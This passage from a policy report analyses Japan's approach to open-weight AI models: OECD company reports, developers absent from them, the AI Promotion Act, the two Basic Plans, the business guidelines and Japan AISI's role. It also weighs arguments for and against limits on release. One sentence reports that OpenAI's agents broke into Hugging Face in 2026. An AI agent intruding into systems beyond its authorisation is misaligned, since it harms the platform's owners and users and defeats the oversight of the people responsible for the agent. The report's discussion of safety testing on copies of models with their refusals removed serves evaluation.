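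Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, that the OECD's analysis had shown wide variance between the reports, partly because the form was so unstructured. He also pointed to the companies' emphasis on EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance. That emphasis matches the categories that SoftBank and NTT borrowed, and it helps to explain why several Japanese companies had a ready answer about high-risk uses but none about published weights.

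The OECD addressed open weights directly in a different publication, *AI Openness: A Primer for Policymakers*. An OECD article introducing it, *AI openness*, begins with gpt-oss and the dispute over whether that release was a victory for transparency or a help to malicious users. The primer is meant to help governments weigh such trade-offs, not companies filling in the questionnaire, but developers have to settle the same trade-offs before they release weights.

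### Developers who are missing from the list

The most widely used open-weight models come largely from companies that have never filed a report. Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot did not file in either year. They are absent for different reasons, and only some of them could have filed.

Meta could have filed a report, since it is based in an eligible country, and it helped the OECD draft the questionnaire in 2024. It chose not to file in 2025 or in the first eleven months of 2026, and its reasons are not public. A company may object to the form, find it too much work for too little benefit, or prefer to publish the same information on its own website.

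Mistral AI is also eligible and has pledged to file. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, but Mistral AI had not appeared on the list by then or three months later. The deadline is now 15 January 2027, so the company still has time to file.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot are Chinese, and China does not appear to meet any of the OECD's conditions for taking part, so their absence is not evidence of reluctance. Alibaba, which has offices in Japan and Singapore, might be able to file through a foreign subsidiary, but it is unclear whether the OECD would accept a subsidiary's account of models that its parent developed in China. The Emirati publisher of the Falcon models cannot file either.

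Other eligible publishers are missing too, including NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data along with its weights. Hugging Face, the most important hosting platform, is also missing, though the form has no role that fits it.

These gaps matter to Japanese companies because many of them build on other developers' models. Rakuten filed a report, but it adapted a model from DeepSeek, which cannot file one. The Tokyo company that fine-tunes a foreign model on medical Japanese would have the same problem if its base model came from China.

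### How much silence proves

If a company wrote nothing about altered copies, that is probably only weak evidence that it does nothing about them. The OECD did not ask about the subject, and many careful companies probably would not mention it unprompted.

Readers could learn more from a developer's silence about testing altered copies of a model before publishing it if the OECD questionnaire asked about such tests directly. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all developers run these tests and that one in five of those would mention them without being asked. Out of 100 developers, 10 would mention the tests, 40 would run them without mentioning them, and 50 would not run them. Since 40 of the 90 silent developers run the tests, a reader who saw no mention of them could lower the estimated chance that a developer runs them only from 50% to 44%. If the OECD asked directly and nine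 in ten of the developers that run the tests reported them, 45 would mention them and only 5 of the 55 silent developers, or 9%, would be running them.

Microsoft's red team had tested the Phi models, but this appeared in another document, not in the company's filed report. Google published model cards for Gemma but did not draw on them in its answers. A reader who relied on the filed reports alone would have underestimated what both companies had done.

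A report can also omit an open model because the company filed before releasing it. OpenAI's first report, for example, doesn't mention gpt-oss. Because companies report yearly, a report can stay out of date for months if a company releases its first open model soon after filing.

If a report does not mention a company's open models, readers should not assume that its general statements cover them. ABEJA's claim of real-time monitoring, and the statements by Preferred Networks and SoftBank that they have had no AI incidents, are good evidence about systems that the companies run themselves. For copies that other people run, having no known incidents may only mean that nobody has reported a problem. Similarly, Google's account of phased launches does not show that it released Gemma in phases.

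The statements companies do make also vary in strength as evidence. SoftBank's statement about model cards is easy to verify because the cards are public. Its statement that projects go through review meetings is harder to verify, and the OECD does not check it. Rakuten's claim that its open models help companies and researchers is probably true to some degree, but it appears in the section where the OECD invites companies to describe their good works, and companies had no reason to list drawbacks there.

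Buyers can ask developers for information that is not in the filed reports. A hospital considering PLaMo, Sarashina or Rakuten AI 3.0, for example, can write to the developer and ask whether it tested a copy of the model with the refusals removed, which version it tested, and what it found. If the developer does not answer, the hospital learns much more than it could from a gap in the filed report.

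## Japan's position on restricting open release

Japan's government promotes open-weight models in both of its national AI plans and lets developers decide whether to publish them. It has not declared that weights should always be free to circulate, and in July 2026 it promised to keep reviewing its AI law as the most capable models create more serious risks. The claim that Japan is reluctant to endorse limits on open release is therefore mostly an inference from what the government funds, encourages and leaves voluntary.

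### The AI law and the two national plans

The AI Promotion Act (Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology) took full effect in September 2025. A government outline of the bill from December 2024 lists four principles: Japan should keep its ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, promote AI at every stage from basic research to everyday use, ensure that people develop and use it transparently and properly, and take a leading part in international cooperation. None of the four concerns how a developer distributes a model. They do not settle whether to restrict open release, since a supporter of open release could appeal to transparency and an opponent to proper development.

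The Act's silence on open release favours it, because developers may do what no law forbids. Under Article 16, the government can study harms and respond to them, and it has named deepfakes as one subject of study. If someone altered a Japanese open-weight model to make sexual images of real people, officials could investigate under that article and advise the companies involved, but they could not recall copies of the model.

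The Cabinet adopted the first plan required by the Act, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) from Japan's Cabinet Office, on 23 December 2025. In it, the government commits to making Japan a hub for trustworthy AI and fostering an "ecosystem" that includes open-source and open-weight models, and says, "We will pursue open development." The plan lists criminal use, disinformation and cyberattacks among the risks of AI, but does not connect any of them with published weights or restrict what a developer may publish.

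*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, dated 14 July 2026, has the same aim in slightly different words. The ecosystem should now be "highly trustworthy", and Japan will build an international network with "like-minded countries and others" rather than the first plan's "other countries". Both English versions are provisional translations, so the change may mean little. If it is deliberate, it narrows the choice of partners but not the kinds of model Japan supports.

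Both plans define a model as open-weight if its trained weights are publicly available. This is broader than the definition of "Open Weights AI" in the vocabulary that the G7 digital ministers approved in May 2026, which requires an open-source licence. Under the Japanese definition, a model that anyone may download but only researchers may use is still open-weight. The government kept this definition two months after the G7 agreed on the narrower one, so developers cannot assume that the term means the same in Japanese policy as in a G7 text.

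The second plan also uses "open" in ways that could be mistaken for support for publishing weights. The government uses open "AI Sovereignty" to mean avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company while still cooperating with partners. It also plans to make GENAI, the AI platform for its own staff, open-source so that local governments can adopt it more easily. Officials use models through GENAI, and publishing the platform's code would not require anyone to publish those models' weights.

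### How the business guidelines pass on the code

Japanese developers are most likely to encounter the G7 code in the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) publish jointly. The two ministries first issued the guidelines in April 2024, merging three earlier sets, and released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines address AI developers, providers who build AI into products and services, and businesses that use it.

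The ministries reprint all eleven actions in the part for developers and "encourage" companies that build advanced systems to refer to them. Developers who follow the code are "expected" to take part in the OECD reporting framework. The ministries use firmer wording for the G7's twelve shorter principles for all AI actors, saying that businesses involved with any AI system "should act in accordance with" them. None of these provisions is binding.

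Japan's AI Guidelines for Business reprint Action 6, on keeping weights in a secure environment with limited access, but do not specify whether it covers weights that a developer chooses to publish. The ministries' summary slides, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), list another section on the code in the appendix, which is about putting the guidelines into practice.

Some of the Japanese ministries' advice affects open-weight developers. The ministries count post-training (further training of a finished model) as part of a developer's role, and the Japanese text, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), lists fine-tuning as one of the main post-training methods. A Tokyo company that adapts a foreign model to medical Japanese is therefore a developer under the guidelines. The G7 left this point unclear in its code.

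The ministries also advise such a company to check, when choosing a pre-trained model, whether the licence allows commercial use, what data the original developer used, what computing resources the model needs, and whether the model is authentic. They treat building on someone else's model as normal and do not tell companies to prefer a Japanese one. A company that wanted to build on Rakuten AI 3.0 would have trouble finding out what data the original developer used, though, because Rakuten did not name its base model.

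A third passage is more favourable to open-weight developers. In the Japanese text, businesses should avoid harm from uses that depart from a system's intended purpose "within the range of their control". Developers have no control over other people's copies, so this applies in full before the weights are released but hardly applies afterwards. The ministries also want humans to be able to control AI systems, with regular monitoring where a system's nature and uses call for it. An open-weight developer cannot ensure this for other people's copies, and the ministries do not explain which passage should prevail.

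The guidelines also leave out some of the people and organizations that matter most after an open release. They do not cover anyone who uses AI outside business, such as a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals. None of the three roles fits a hosting platform that only stores files. The ministries say university staff may find the guidelines helpful but are not AI businesses, so a university group that publishes a small model may not be fully covered either.

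The guidelines neither favour nor restrict open release. The ministries accept that companies will build on available models, and the code they pass on has no rule about publishing weights. They rely on reputation to encourage businesses to act responsibly, warning that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts inadequate.

### What Japan AISI is for

The government set up Japan AISI on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. MIC and METI describe its work as developing standards and guidance, studying ways to evaluate AI safety, and examining technologies and cases. They do not list approving or blocking releases among its tasks. The institute has published a guide to evaluating AI safety and an evaluation tool, and has compared the Japanese guidelines with the American government's risk management framework.

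Japan AISI is small by the government's own standard. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office promised to double its staff immediately and used as a benchmark the British institute, with its staff of about 200 and initial budget of around 20 billion yen. In the second, the Cabinet Office assigned Japan AISI more work related to national security. The institute is to evaluate the most capable models before they cause harm, measure their hacking ability and help share information in a crisis. Ministries are to use the results when they revise rules and guidelines.

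Japan AISI can test an open-weight model without asking anyone once it is published. The government's measures for AI governance do not require developers to submit models for testing before publication, so the institute will see a model earlier only if the developer chooses to share it.

### Why open models suit Japan

The government is funding Japanese models, and developers have published some of them, including Rakuten AI 3.0, which METI's GENIAC programme helped to fund. Open release has an obvious appeal for the government because public money pays for the training once, and companies, universities and town halls can then use the model without each paying the developer.

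Government funding may increase. Çelebi (2025), in *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI*, reported that the government would give roughly 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company, set up by about ten firms including SoftBank, to build Japan's largest base model. The report relies on one unnamed source, and the company it describes would be separate from any single GENIAC project. If the figure is right, the funding would average 200 billion yen a year, ten times the initial budget of the British institute on which Japan modelled its safety testing. The investors will want a return, so a company on this scale may have less reason than Rakuten to release its weights openly.

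Japan also depends on other countries' open models. Rakuten, for example, built Rakuten AI 3.0 and the earlier RakutenAI-7B on foreign models. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office admits that the gap between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment widened up to 2025, and says Japan should improve at both pre-training and post-training. Post-training is much cheaper if someone else has published a strong base model. A worldwide agreement to keep capable weights private would therefore deprive Japanese developers of models they build on, even if no Japanese company ever published a dangerous one.

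The Cabinet Office also worries about losing access to models. It wants government, defence and critical infrastructure to keep operating through disruptions, partly by managing several models at once. It does not present open weights as the solution, but they would meet this need. A ministry running a downloaded model on its own machines could not have lost access to it the way Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month before the plan.

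Japan has long preferred voluntary rules, and it brought that preference to the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023. MIC and METI explain that Japan needs AI to compensate for a shrinking workforce, that laws take effect too slowly for the technology, and that detailed duties might inhibit innovation. They trace Japan's international work on AI principles back to a proposal at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. One of the three sets of guidelines they merged was a draft that Japan had written for international discussion. Still, Japan was not solely responsible for the code's voluntary form, because the other members had to agree and much of the wording came from the voluntary commitments of American companies.

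### What Japan accepted in the G7

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 ministers remarked that users of open-source AI are "not exempt" from the relevant principles, an early sign that Japan did not want open release to remove all responsibility. The remark does not appear where MIC and METI reprint those principles for Japanese businesses.

Under the French presidency in 2026, Japan also agreed to the vocabulary of open AI, in which the ministers weighed the benefits of openness, such as digital autonomy, against its security risks. The vocabulary is non-binding and cannot restrict a release, but by agreeing to it Japan accepted that openness has drawbacks.

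Japan's plans closely match the first half of that balance, but the passages where the government promotes open models omit the second half. The government discusses cyberattacks at length elsewhere in the second plan, but not as a risk to weigh against publishing weights. Readers cannot tell from a joint G7 text which government asked for which phrase, so Japan may have argued for the cautions or merely accepted them.

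At the leaders' summit a few weeks later, the French and Canadian leaders shared the Japanese government's worry about losing access to AI. All three countries therefore have a reason to be wary of strict limits on open models.

### Is Japan reluctant to limit release?

The table sets out where each document stands, and how the government could still arrive at a limit.

| Text | Position on open release | Possible route to a later limit |
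|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, as outlined in December 2024 | Not among its four principles | Studies under Article 16, or an amendment |
| First plan, December 2025 | Favours it | Revision, in principle every year |
| Business guidelines, March 2026 | Neither for nor against | Updates, since the ministries treat the text as a living document |
| G7 vocabulary, May 2026 | Sees benefits and risks | None in the text itself |
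| Second plan, July 2026 | Favours it | Review of the Act and related rules |

The best evidence that Japan is reluctant to restrict open release comes from comparing the two plans. In the seven months between them, the government became much more worried about advanced AI. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office describes AI agents that find unknown software flaws and carry out attacks by themselves, and sets out a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. It asked for better defences but kept its support for open-weight models without adding limits, such as restricting that support to models below some level of hacking ability.

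That falls short of opposing limits. A government that had never considered the question, or was waiting for other countries to act first, would have written much the same. The first plan does not rule limits out. Both plans aim for a *trustworthy* ecosystem that includes open models, and the government could later decide that a particular model does not belong in it.

There is also evidence that Japan may favor restrictions. The Cabinet Office's second plan commits the government to reviewing the AI Act "proactively and continuously" because of highly capable models, and gives Japan AISI a part in developing international regulations and standards. The plan also calls for technical controls such as guardrails, which are especially hard to reconcile with open weights, and for Japan to take a leading role in discussions on governing frontier AI. Japan intends to host an international AI summit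 soon, where other governments may ask it to state its view on open weights directly.

Japan also uses some binding rules. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office promised a bill on personal data in AI development, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it within seven months, before the second plan. The law, meant to help AI developers, lets companies share personal data without a person's consent if the data is used solely for AI development and similar work that counts as compiling statistics. It also penalises those who break these conditions. Its quick passage weakens the argument that legislation is always too slow for AI, though it is easier to loosen a rule than to impose one.

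The second plan is dated 14 July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is too early to show how Japan responded to the year's worst security incidents. The next annual revision will be a better test. If the government again promotes open-weight models without conditions after a year of such incidents, the natural explanation will be that it is reluctant to restrict them.

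### The case for Japan's stance

The most convincing argument against a Japanese limit is that it would achieve little on its own. If the government had stopped Rakuten from publishing Rakuten AI 3.0, anyone could still have downloaded the DeepSeek model it is built on. Japan would have lost a model that is good at Japanese while barely hindering criminals. The same is true of any Japanese model that is well behind the best open ones.

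Autonomy is also a strong argument for open release. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to be able to choose and operate AI whenever it needs to. Buying from several closed providers reduces the risk of losing access, but if they are all in one country, that country's government can cut them all off. A downloaded model protects against this better than any contract can, though it is less capable.

MIC and METI also argue that businesses should match their precautions to the risk, because too many precautions can discourage people from using AI at all. A fixed rule against publishing weights above a certain size would block harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. This is a good objection to a size limit, but it mostly wouldn't apply to a limit based on tests of dangerous abilities.

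### The case against it

Japan's government calls its approach "agile governance". Officials and companies try something, check the result and adjust, in a spirit the Cabinet Office describes as a "perpetual beta". This approach depends on correcting mistakes, which works for a hosted service but not for weights that a developer has already published. A government that follows this approach would therefore need to be stricter before an open release than before almost any other decision about AI, and Japan's documents do not make that distinction.

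The argument that Japanese limits would achieve little also holds only while Japanese models trail the leading open ones. The reported trillion-yen company is meant to change that, and Japan may already be closer to the front in specialised fields. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office supports foundation models for life sciences and AI for drug discovery. Developers usually publish the weights of biological models, and even small ones can be dangerous. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office asks the police and two other bodies to prepare for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, but does not link this to the models that the state is helping to build.

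Some of the researchers and critics already discussed, including Tse and colleagues and Transformer, would accept or want firmer limits. Casper and colleagues are more hesitant. None of them was writing about Japan.

Supporters and critics of Japan's stance disagree mainly about timing. Supporters think the government can wait for evidence that a particular kind of open model is dangerous before restricting it. Critics reply that this evidence will probably arrive after the model is published, when a restriction can only protect against later models. Testing before release would give both sides some of what they want, but in Japan developers choose whether to do it.

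The government could change that without a new law by attaching conditions to its funding. Rakuten received GENIAC support and published no safety results, so the programme either did not require public results or did not enforce the requirement. METI could ask every developer it funds to name the base model, test a copy with the refusals removed, and show the results to Japan AISI before publishing the weights. The Tokyo company could meet those conditions with a small part of its budget, and a developer who disliked them could still publish a model at its own expense.
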